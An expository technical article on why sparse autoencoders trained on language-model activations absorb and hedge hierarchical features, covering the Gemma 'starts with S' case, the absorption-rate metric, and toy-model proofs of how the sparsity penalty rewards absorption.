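# Why sparse autoencoders absorb and hedge features that form a hierarchy

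## Sparse autoencoders, their loss and features that form a hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as a country or a part of speech. SAEs are a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

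The learned list does not always match the concepts in the data. Two faults, feature absorption and feature hedging, arise when the occurrences of concepts are correlated. They are clearest when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Since 2024, researchers have used small artificial data sets and algebra to work out which parts of the training procedure cause each fault.

### Activations as sums of directions

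Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a language model, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. SAE research instead uses directions in the space of activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to one such direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

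A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, yet language models seem to represent far more than d concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that they do this by letting the directions overlap slightly. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) shows that projecting an activation onto the direction of concept i returns the strength of i plus some cross-talk. This cross-talk is the sum, over every other concept j, of the strength of j times the overlap between the directions of i and j. It stays small as long as few concepts are present at once.

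Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, collect counterexamples to the linear hypothesis, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The theory of absorption and hedging assumes that the linear hypothesis is true and describes the errors an SAE makes even then.

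A *feature* is a direction that represents one concept in the network under study. A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature. Older papers use "feature" for both.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The task is an old one. Work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing already looked for a dictionary of directions from which every data point could be built with only a few entries. Classical methods search for the best combination afresh for each data point, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. An SAE computes the combination in one step. For an activation a, its two halves are

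f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has an encoder vector, which is one row of the matrix W_enc. The inner product of this vector with the activation, after subtracting a constant vector b_dec, measures how well the two match. The bias b_enc shifts that score up or down. The function σ then sets most latents to exactly zero. In the simplest case, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent *fires* when its entry in f is above zero.

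The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder vector, one column of W_dec, and adds it to the output in proportion to its activation. The decoder vectors together form the *dictionary*. A latent's encoder vector, which determines when it fires, can diverge from its decoder vector during training, except in *tied* SAEs, which force the two to be the same.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss, averaged over many activations:

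loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy; its average is the mean squared error, or MSE. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are present, so that a = animal + dog. The squared distance is 1 if the copy contains only "animal", and 0.25 if it contains "animal" and half of "dog". The second term penalizes using many latents, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs add the third, an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

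Zhao argues that the loss should penalize active latents because reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between dictionaries. If two latents fire on every input, rotating their directions within the plane they span leaves reconstruction just as good, so neither direction has a specific meaning. But if most inputs need only one of the two, a rotation would make both fire on those inputs, so a sparsity penalty selects the original pair.

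The loss has no term for the true features. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and researchers use it because they expect the true features to be the best latents for this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case where this expectation fails. An infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

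### How an SAE is kept sparse

The most direct choice for S(f) is L0, the number of latents that fire, so each firing latent adds λ to the loss. But this count does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore used L1, the sum of the activations. Two latents at 0.5 each have the same L1 penalty as one latent at 1, but twice the L0 penalty.

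*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes side effects of the L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of activations as well as the number of active latents. For example, if a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 should write a feature of strength 1, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent writes 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage. An SAE could also reduce the L1 penalty without changing its output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, so trainers usually hold the decoder vectors at length 1.

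Rajamanoharan and colleagues returned to penalizing L0, the number of active latents. Their JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold and sets activations below it to zero. Because L0 has no usable slope, they train the thresholds with an estimated one. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, uses this design.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) loosened this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so each input keeps k activations only on average. In their experiments some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

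For both designs S = 0, so apart from the auxiliary term the loss is only reconstruction error, even though people speak of "sparsity pressure" in every SAE. Suppose an SAE can reconstruct some input perfectly with either 20 latents or 19. With an L0 penalty, the loss is lower by λ when it uses 19. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, the loss is the same either way. Using one fewer latent lowers the loss under TopK only when the SAE has reached its limit on active latents and the freed slot can go to a latent that reduces the error.

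*Priors in Time* (2025) makes the same point in terms of constrained optimisation. It describes BatchTopK as minimising MSE subject to a limit on the average number of active latents. The whole batch shares one multiplier, which is in effect a penalty on each active latent, while TopK has a separate multiplier for each input. The reconstruction problem determines these multipliers, whereas λ is set in advance. Some SAEs combine TopK with an explicit sparsity term. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, proposes two regularizers that act on the activations before the TopK step in SAEs for vision models.

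### Too few latents, or too few allowed to fire

An SAE can be limited by its width or its L0. *Width* is the number of latents in the dictionary, and if it is too small, some features have no latent of their own on any input. L0 is the number of latents that fire on an input, usually given as an average. If it is too low, the SAE may have all the latents it needs but cannot use enough of them at once.

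Suppose there are five features, and each input contains two of them. An SAE with four latents, two of which can fire at once, is too narrow to give each feature its own latent. An SAE with five latents is wide enough, but if its L0 is limited to one, only one latent can fire for the two features in each input. The number of latents and the L0 are separate limits, so raising one does not raise the other.

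In practice the two numbers differ by orders of magnitude. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents with k between 16 and 64. TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, whereas L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reach it by way of λ, and in every design the width is a separate choice. (Matryoshka SAEs, which nest several dictionaries inside one another, have several widths at once.)

Nobody knows the right value of either for a real language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. This is an inference, since the number of true features is unknown, but it is reasonable because even very wide SAEs appear to miss features. The paper's artificial benchmark reproduces this situation with 16,384 features, about 34 of them active on a typical input, and a recommended SAE width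 of only 4,096.

### Parents, children and looser relations

Two features form a *strict hierarchy* when one, the *child*, fires only if the other, the *parent*, fires. "Dog" is a child of "animal" because every dog is an animal, but "animal" can fire without "dog", for example on a cat. A hierarchy can have several levels, such as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal", and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" may be mutually exclusive.

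Three probabilities describe how a parent feature and its child fire on an input: p11 that both fire, p10 that only the parent fires, and p01 that only the child fires. The remaining probability is that neither fires. In a strict hierarchy, the child never fires without the parent, so p01 = 0.

The same notation covers weaker relations, with "first" and "second" in place of "parent" and "child". The values below follow from the conditional probabilities that *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses in its experiments. In all of them, the first feature fires on a quarter of inputs.

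| Relation | p11 (both) | p10 (first alone) | p01 (second alone) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Positive correlation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Independence | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Anti-correlation | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The top three rows have the same p11 and p10 and differ only in how often the second feature fires without the first, so the relation can't be determined from how often the two fire together. Two features are independent if p11 equals the product of their overall rates, (p11 + p10) × (p11 + p01). In the third row that product is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which matches p11. If p11 is larger than the product, the features are positively correlated. If it is smaller, they are anti-correlated, which is common in language. For example, a text about French poetry is less likely than most to mention Harry Potter.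 A strict hierarchy is also positively correlated by this test, with the further condition that the child never fires without the parent.

The parent does sometimes fire alone. If p10 were also zero, the two features would only ever appear as a sum, and, as Zhao notes, no method that learns only from reconstruction could reliably separate them.

If each feature has strength 1 whenever it fires, a strict hierarchy produces only three activations: zero, animal, and animal + dog. The average loss is the sum of the losses on these three, each weighted by its probability. An SAE that copies "animal" perfectly but doesn't represent "dog" makes no error on the first two and an error of 1 on the third, so its MSE is p11, or 0.05 with the values in the table.

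### Toy models and what counts as success

A toy model lets an experimenter check a dictionary against the true features, which nobody can do in a language model because nobody has a list of them. She chooses the feature directions, how often each feature fires and which features fire together. She then adds up the directions of the features that fire on each draw and trains an SAE on the resulting vectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same method to test the metrics for grading SAEs, since researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic data.

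Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a typical small case with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. Success means that the SAE has one latent per true feature, in any order, and that each latent fires exactly when its feature is present and writes only that feature's direction. If the dictionary is too narrow for this, the best possible result is that each latent follows a single feature and ignores the rest.

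Larger toy models need numerical scores. *SynthSAEBench* finds the best pairing of latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. It also counts how many different features the latents track and measures how well each latent detects its feature.

Toy models also help to show whether a fault lies in the loss or in the optimisation. Since the true features are known, researchers can write down the ideal SAE by hand and compute its loss. If a trained SAE has the wrong dictionary but a *lower* loss than the ideal one, the fault is in the loss, and better optimisation will not help. Failures in toy models carry over to language models more safely than successes do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails where the linear hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, though one that passes may still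 fail there.

*Absorption* is the failure in which the output of the child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent does not activate whenever the child is present. For example, an "animal" latent would activate on a cat but not on a dog, because the "dog" latent would supply the "animal" direction instead.

*Hedging* occurs when a latent includes part of a correlated feature that the SAE cannot represent separately. If a dictionary had no latent for "dog", the encoder and decoder vectors of its "animal" latent would both point mostly along "animal" and partly along "dog".

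## The missing "starts with S": how absorption was found, 2023 to September 2024

Before anyone described absorption, researchers had noticed a related but less troubling effect. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model and found that where a narrow SAE had one latent for a concept, a wider one often had several, each for a more specific version of it. They called this *feature splitting*.

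One of their examples is base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Each of the three fired on only some base64 strings, which looked like a bug until closer inspection showed that one fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on strings that encode ordinary text. Together, the three covered the same tokens as the original latent.

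Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrower SAE would then summarise that set, and choosing exactly the right width would matter less than it seemed.

### Latents for combinations of features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suspected that some latents in the wider dictionaries did not match features in the language model. These dictionaries contained latents for "the" in mathematical prose and for "the" in physics writing. The model might instead have one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and the SAE might have given latents to common combinations of them. With enough of these combinations in its dictionary, the SAE would not need a general latent for "the".

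His argument rests on the L1 penalty. Suppose there are three perpendicular features of length 1 and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 often fire together, while feature 3 is rare and fires alone. If each feature has its own latent, an input with features 1 and 2 activates two latents at strength 1, so the activations sum to 2. The SAE could instead use feature 3's latent to represent the combination of features 1 and 2. That combination has length √2, so a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41. If the other two latents stay inactive on such inputs, the L1 penalty for each input is 0.59λ lower.

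Whenever feature 3 fires, the swap adds a squared error of 1 but removes the penalty of λ for feature 3's latent. With λ = 0.2 and ignoring shrinkage, the swap lowers the loss if features 1 and 2 fire together more than about seven times as often as feature 3 fires. The SAE then has a latent for the combination of features 1 and 2, which is not itself a feature, and no latent for feature 3.

Adding latents may not fix this. If features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the SAE may use the extra latents for more versions of the same combination. Lowering λ weakens the incentive to combine features, but also the pressure towards sparsity that makes the latents interpretable. Till proposed penalizing overlap between decoder vectors instead.

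The dictionaries alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right. In the comments on the post, one reader reported that the decoder vectors of an SAE for GPT-2 small were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. Both Till's account and the conjecture that true features come in tight clusters predict this. In Till's account, the vectors are close because "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics share a component.

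A toy model could at least test whether SAEs ever behave as Till feared. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from March 2024, drew on an example by Chris Olah in which every input combines a colour with a shape, such as a red triangle. The post used the smallest version, which has two sets of two features, and each input contained one feature from each set. A tiny network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and the authors trained SAEs on the compressed activations.

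Most of the SAEs learned pairs of features. In Olah's terms, they had a latent for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle". Varying both the learning rate and the L1 coefficient by a factor of 100 revealed no setting that reliably prevented this.

If every input is a pair, pairs are arguably the natural units of the data, and one reader considered the result a success for the SAE. Coauthor Evan Anders replied that he called it a failure because researchers use SAEs to find the underlying features. He and his coauthors had also trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. These SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

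Till's proposed penalty did not help in this model either. The four pair directions are a rotated copy of the four true directions, so a penalty on overlap is the same for both sets. In one variant, some decoder vectors collapsed onto each other.

The two-by-two case is also unusually favourable to pairs, because there are as many pairs as features. Olah's three shapes and five colours make 15 pairs from only 8 features, so each pair is much rarer than the shape or colour in it. The post predicted that SAEs would recover the true features once the sets were large enough. It therefore showed that an SAE can learn combinations, but not how often this happens in a language model.

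### The word "short"

To check an SAE on a real model, researchers needed a concept for which they could label every input correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token, which an experimenter can label by looking at the token. Language models receive text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments, without direct access to the letters inside them. A model that can name the first letter of "dog" must therefore have learned it and represent it somewhere in its activations.

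They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a *linear probe* for each letter on these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The direction that separated words starting with S from all others served as the best available stand-in for the feature "starts with S".

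They then looked in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent closest to each probe. They usually found one clear candidate, or at most a few. They scored the candidates on precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant words on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the latents tended to be precise but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best value differed from letter to letter.

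Chanin and colleagues judged latents, which had learned without labels, against a probe trained to identify first letters. They considered this fair because they had picked latents that looked like first-letter detectors, and an interpretable latent should behave as its activations suggest. They also checked that the language model's output depended on these latents. In the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent could make the model name the wrong letter. The effect varied widely around the average, with the answer switching completely for some words and not changing at all for others.

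The clearest case is in an SAE for layer 3, with a width of 16k and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and Gemma can name the word's first letter, so the activation does contain that information.

A different latent, 1085, fires on "short". It responds to variants of that one word, including "SHORT" in capitals. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words. Since 5 × 0.12 is 0.60, close to 0.52, latent 1085 adds about as much of the S direction to the output as latent 6510 normally would.

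A latent can overlap with the probe without the language model using the overlapping part, so the researchers ran an *ablation*, setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's answer changed. They scored an answer as the model's logit (its raw score) for the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction errors back to its output so that those errors would not affect the result.

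Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6 points, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. The researchers then removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder vector and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The part of the latent specific to "short" therefore contributed almost nothing to the answer, and the small S component must have been responsible.

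This differs from the splitting that Bricken and colleagues had described. Chanin and colleagues found ordinary splitting in Gemma Scope too, where one SAE for layer 0 has a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". A researcher can describe each with a short rule. Latent 6510 can't be described that way, because it stands for "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". Someone who looks only at the words on which it fires won't see the exceptions.

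The main concern in "A is for Absorption" is concepts for which nobody has labels. Someone who finds a latent for deceptive behaviour might rely on it to detect deception, even though it doesn't fire on some cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. Absorption also makes it harder to trace a model's computation through its latents, because a step that should need only the "starts with S" latent also needs every latent that has absorbed that feature.

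### Measuring the absorption rate

One striking word does not show how common the problem is. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an *absorption rate*, which they computed for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. A sparse probe predicts the letter from the best k latents, starting with k = 1. If an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, it counts as part of an ordinary split and joins the main latents.
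2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate the ablation effect of every latent, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurts the answer most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.
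5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the linear probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 words that start with S. The main latents miss 80 of them, and 50 of those 80 pass both tests in step 4. The absorption rate is then 50/1,000, or 5%. The other 30 misses still lower the recall of the main latents, but they do not count as absorption.

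Step 1 keeps ordinary splitting out of the absorption count. For the letter "L" in the layer 0 SAE, going from one latent to two raised F1 by around 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The two latents, one for lowercase and one for capital, therefore both count as main latents, and a word is a candidate for absorption only if neither fires.

"A is for Absorption" chose its thresholds by inspecting the data, so readers may suspect that they were tuned to produce the result. The paper argues that the exact values matter little. Any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 detects splits well, and most absorbing latents have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the 0.025 threshold. The paper considers any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for the lead over the runner-up. The "short" case passes both tests in step 4 by a wide margin.

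The metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses a word if two latents supply the letter together, since neither then has a dominant effect. It also misses partial absorption, because step 2 excludes any word on which a main latent fires, even weakly.

The ablation test also stops working after layer 17, about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it must answer. After that, changing the activation at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, so ablation can't identify an absorbing latent there even if one exists. "A is for Absorption" suggests that absorption continues in the later layers.

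A later revision of the paper describes a version that avoids ablation. It measures what share of the S direction in the original activation comes from a given latent:

share of latent l = (â_l · d) / (a · d)

Here a is the activation, d is the probe direction, and â_l is what latent l writes (its activation times its decoder vector). A latent counts as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold. This test works in every layer, and researchers can extend it to several absorbing latents or to main latents that fire weakly. But it no longer shows that the language model uses what the latent writes, so the authors preferred the stricter test for a first demonstration.

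### More absorption in wider and sparser SAEs

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 0 to 17, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs (65k latents versus 16k) and in sparser ones (lower L0). The rate varied widely between letters and followed no obvious pattern across layers.

The effect of width casts some doubt on the view that a bigger dictionary gives a more faithful picture. Wider SAEs probably absorb more because they have room for more latents dedicated to single words such as "short", and each of these can absorb a first letter. Lowering L0 plausibly increases absorption too, because the SAE can use fewer latents per word, which favours a latent that represents both the word and its first letter.

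Raising L0 to reduce absorption makes first-letter latents less precise, because they then fire on words that start with other letters. Some absorption also remained in latents with high recall. Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting width and sparsity could reduce absorption but not remove it.

All the Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU design, so their results alone couldn't show whether absorption was specific to that design or to Gemma. The revised paper added SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also absorbed a parent feature in artificial data.

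### A cause without a proof

Chanin and colleagues suspected that the sparsity term causes absorption whenever a rare feature always occurs with a common one. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE that represents both features with one latent needs one fewer active latent. This explanation is consistent with the higher absorption rates at low L0. It resembles Till's argument about combinations, but here the SAE also keeps a general "starts with S" latent, which doesn't fire on exceptions such as "short".

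The Gemma experiments could not confirm this explanation. Researchers cannot vary how often "short" and "starts with S" occur together in a trained language model to see how the SAE responds, and they do not know the model's true features. The probe estimates the S direction, but they have no independent measurement of a pure "short" direction to compare with latent 1085. The latent's overlap of 0.12 with the S direction could mean that the SAE has mixed two features, or that Gemma's own direction for "short" points partly along S.

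*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up from October 2024, acknowledged that the hypothesis was unproven and set out to test it in a toy model with four features.

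## Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption: the toy model of October 2024

The experimenter sets the features in a toy model at right angles to each other, so any mixing of features must come from the SAE. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports two runs on nearly the same data. The four features fired independently in the first run, but in the second run, one feature was the child of another.

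The task is deliberately easy. The four features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other, and four latents are enough to reconstruct every input almost perfectly. If the SAE still learns something other than the true features, a shortage of latents can't be the reason. The SAE trained on 100 million activations with an L1 penalty coefficient of only 0.00003.

### One change to the firing pattern

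In both runs, the first feature, which later becomes the parent, fired on 25% of inputs, and each of the other three fired on 5%. When the features fired independently, the first two appeared together on 1.25% of inputs, and the second appeared without the first on 3.75%. In that run, the SAE learned one latent per feature, with matching encoder and decoder vectors.

In the second run, the second feature fired only when the first did. Its overall rate was still 5%, so p11 = 0.05, p10 = 0.20 and p01 = 0, as in the earlier example of "animal" and "dog". The directions, strengths and overall firing rates did not change, so any difference between the two dictionaries must come from which features fire together.

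The second SAE absorbed the parent. Its latents for the two independent features were still correct, but the other two had changed:

| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | the parent is present and the child is absent | parent |
| Child's latent | the child is present | parent + child |
| Third latent | the third feature is present | third feature |
| Fourth latent | the fourth feature is present | fourth feature |

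On a sample input with only the parent, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.99 and all others were inactive. On an input with both parent and child, the parent's latent was inactive and the child's latent had an activation of 1.42. The reconstruction was close to perfect in both cases, so the reconstruction error alone would not show that the parent's latent had failed to activate on the second input.

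Absorption does not happen when the features fire independently, because a latent that writes "parent + child" is useful only if the parent is present. When the child fires alone, such a latent adds a parent that the input doesn't contain, and even at its best activation it leaves a squared error of 0.5. In the independent run, the child fired alone on 3.75% of inputs, so the added error would have far outweighed any reduction in the small sparsity penalty. In the hierarchy, the child never fires without the parent, so this error never occurs.

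The SAE still absorbed the parent into the child's latent when the experimenters put ten features into nine dimensions, so that each feature overlapped with the others by about 10% in cosine similarity. They raised the L1 coefficient to 0.03, a thousand times its earlier value, because the larger set of overlapping features seemed to need it. In a different toy model from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), with several parents and their children, an ordinary SAE also learned parent and child latents with strongly overlapping directions.

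### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

The parent latent's encoder vector contains a negative component of the child feature, which switches the latent off when the child is present. The child latent's decoder vector contains the parent feature as well as the child. The parent's decoder vector and the child's encoder vector are both correct.

In the fully absorbed solution, the parent's latent can have the encoder vector parent − child, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent and −0.71 with the child. The child's latent has a decoder vector parallel to parent + child, so its similarity with each is 0.71. A researcher who knows the true features can therefore recognise absorption from two tables of cosine similarities, one for the encoder and one for the decoder.

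This asymmetry might help to find absorption in language models, where the true features are unknown. One reader of the post suggested ranking inputs twice for each latent, once by their match with its encoder vector and once by their match with its decoder vector. For a "dog" latent that has absorbed "animal", the encoder ranking should contain dogs and the decoder ranking should also contain other animals. Chanin and colleagues also mention the asymmetry as a possible test, but they warn that the encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons. Superposition is one likely reason, since an encoder vector that tilts away from overlapping features picks up less interference from them.

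### The proof, step by step

The experiment shows that an SAE can absorb a parent. To show that the loss rewards it for doing so, Chanin and colleagues added a proof to the appendix of their paper. It describes a continuous path from the true features to full absorption, with a number δ that runs from 0 to 1. For each value of δ, the vectors are:

- encoder of the parent's latent: parent − δ · child
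- encoder of the child's latent: child
- decoder of the parent's latent: parent
- decoder of the child's latent: child + δ · parent

When δ = 0, each latent represents its own feature in both the encoder and the decoder, and when δ = 1, the result is the absorbed dictionary from the experiment. The proof assumes perpendicular features of length 1, a ReLU encoder without biases, and a strict hierarchy.

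Take δ = 0.5. If only the parent is present, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 and the child's latent is silent, so the output is exactly the parent. If both are present, the child's latent has an activation of 1. The score of the parent's latent is (parent − 0.5 · child) · (parent + child) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two latents then write

0.5 · parent + (child + 0.5 · parent) = parent + child

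which is again exact. The parent's latent contributes half of the parent direction and the child's latent supplies the other half. For a general δ, the parent's latent contributes 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies δ. The reconstruction error is zero along the whole path, which means that reconstruction gives the SAE no reason to prefer the true features.

The L1 penalty does distinguish between them. An input with only the parent costs 1 whatever the value of δ. An input with both costs (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. Weighted by how often these inputs occur, the expected sum of activations is

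p11(2 − δ) + p10

and its slope with respect to δ is −p11. If the child ever fires, every step towards absorption lowers the loss. With p11 = 0.05 and p10 = 0.20, the expected sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The coefficient λ scales this reduction in the sparsity penalty but does not change its sign. Since the reconstruction error is zero at both ends of the path, the penalty alone determines which end has the lower loss, and even a λ as small as 0.00003 favours absorption.

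### The same path with decoder vectors of length 1

People usually train SAEs with decoder vectors held at length 1, but this proof doesn't apply that constraint. Its decoder vector, child + δ · parent, has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Some of the saving in the proof comes from this extra length, and possibly all of it does.

Chanin and colleagues do not make the correction, but the arithmetic is short. Divide the decoder vector of the child's latent by its length, and multiply its activation by the same amount so that the output stays the same. The activation on an input with both features is then √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the total cost of that input is

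(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, whereas the cost in the proof falls from 2 to 1.

| δ | L1 cost of an input with both features, as in the proof | The same with decoder vectors of length 1 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1 |

The proof's conclusion still holds, but the expected sum of activations falls by 10% instead of 17%, from 0.30 to about 0.27. The penalty still falls at every step, although it falls fastest at the start and less than a third as fast at δ = 1. The experimental result is consistent with the corrected figure, since the child's latent had an activation of 1.42 on the input with both features, very close to √2.

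Geometrically, absorption reduces the penalty by the difference between the length of two sides of a square and the length of its diagonal. Till's argument about feature combinations used the same reduction. Its size depends only slightly on the angle between the features. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 the combined activation has length 1.48, and with −0.1 it has length 1.34, so absorption lowers the penalty from 2 in both cases. This is consistent with the result for ten overlapping features.

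The strengths of the features matter more. If the parent has strength 1 and the child has strength 5, the L1 penalty is 6 with separate latents and √26, or 5.10, with the absorbing latent. Absorption reduces the penalty by 0.90, which is almost all that the parent's latent would add. If the child has a strength of only 0.2, the penalties are 1.20 and 1.02, a difference of 0.18. An L1 penalty should therefore favour absorption most when the child is at least as strong as the parent.

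Some SAEs leave the length of their decoder vectors free and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of the corresponding vector. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this version has the same best solutions as the fixed-length version, up to a rescaling of latents. Leaving the length free may make training easier, but it doesn't change the reward for absorption.

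### Other dictionaries

The proof compares solutions along a single path and ends with the condition that the SAE "learns or is constrained to these forms". It does not rule out a dictionary off that path with an even lower loss and no absorption.

With only two features, no dictionary that reconstructs both inputs perfectly can have a lower L1 penalty than the absorbed one. Because the decoder vectors have length 1, the activations on an input can't add up to less than the length of the vector they produce, just as a route with several legs can't be shorter than the straight line. An input with only the parent has length 1, and an input with both features has length √2. The absorbed dictionary's activations add up to exactly these lengths.

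Dorrell applies this reasoning to very wide dictionaries in general. If two latents fire on a data point and the SAE has unused latents, a new latent that points directly at the data point reproduces it with a lower sparsity penalty. In the limit, every direction that contains data gets its own latent. The parent and child produce only two such directions, parent and parent + child, so two latents are enough to reach the limit.

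The bound is less helpful with more features. The four-feature data also contains sums such as parent + child + third feature, and an SAE with four latents cannot give each sum its own latent. Dorrell's second result, which applies to this data, is a condition that the latents of any locally optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process generated the data. A dictionary is locally optimal if no small change lowers the loss.

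The condition for two latents A and B uses only the inputs on which A is inactive. For each of these inputs, we subtract B's average activation over all inputs from its activation on that input, then divide the result by that average. This gives −1 when B is inactive and a larger number when B is active. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors must lie between the smallest and largest of these values. The same must hold with A and B exchanged.

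Let A be a latent that fires for every occurrence of the parent and B a latent for the child. When the parent is absent, so is the child, and B gives −1 on every such input. The range is then a single point, and the condition holds only if the cosine similarity is 1, which would make the two latents identical. The true features are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0 and they fail the condition. Dorrell concludes that strictly nested latents cannot be part of an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them.

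The absorbed dictionary passes this test. Its parent latent is silent on inputs with neither feature and on inputs with both. The child latent's value is −1 when neither feature is present and, at a firing rate of 5%, 19 when both are. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors is −0.71, which lies between −1 and 19. With the latents' roles swapped, the range is −1 to 4, which also contains −0.71.

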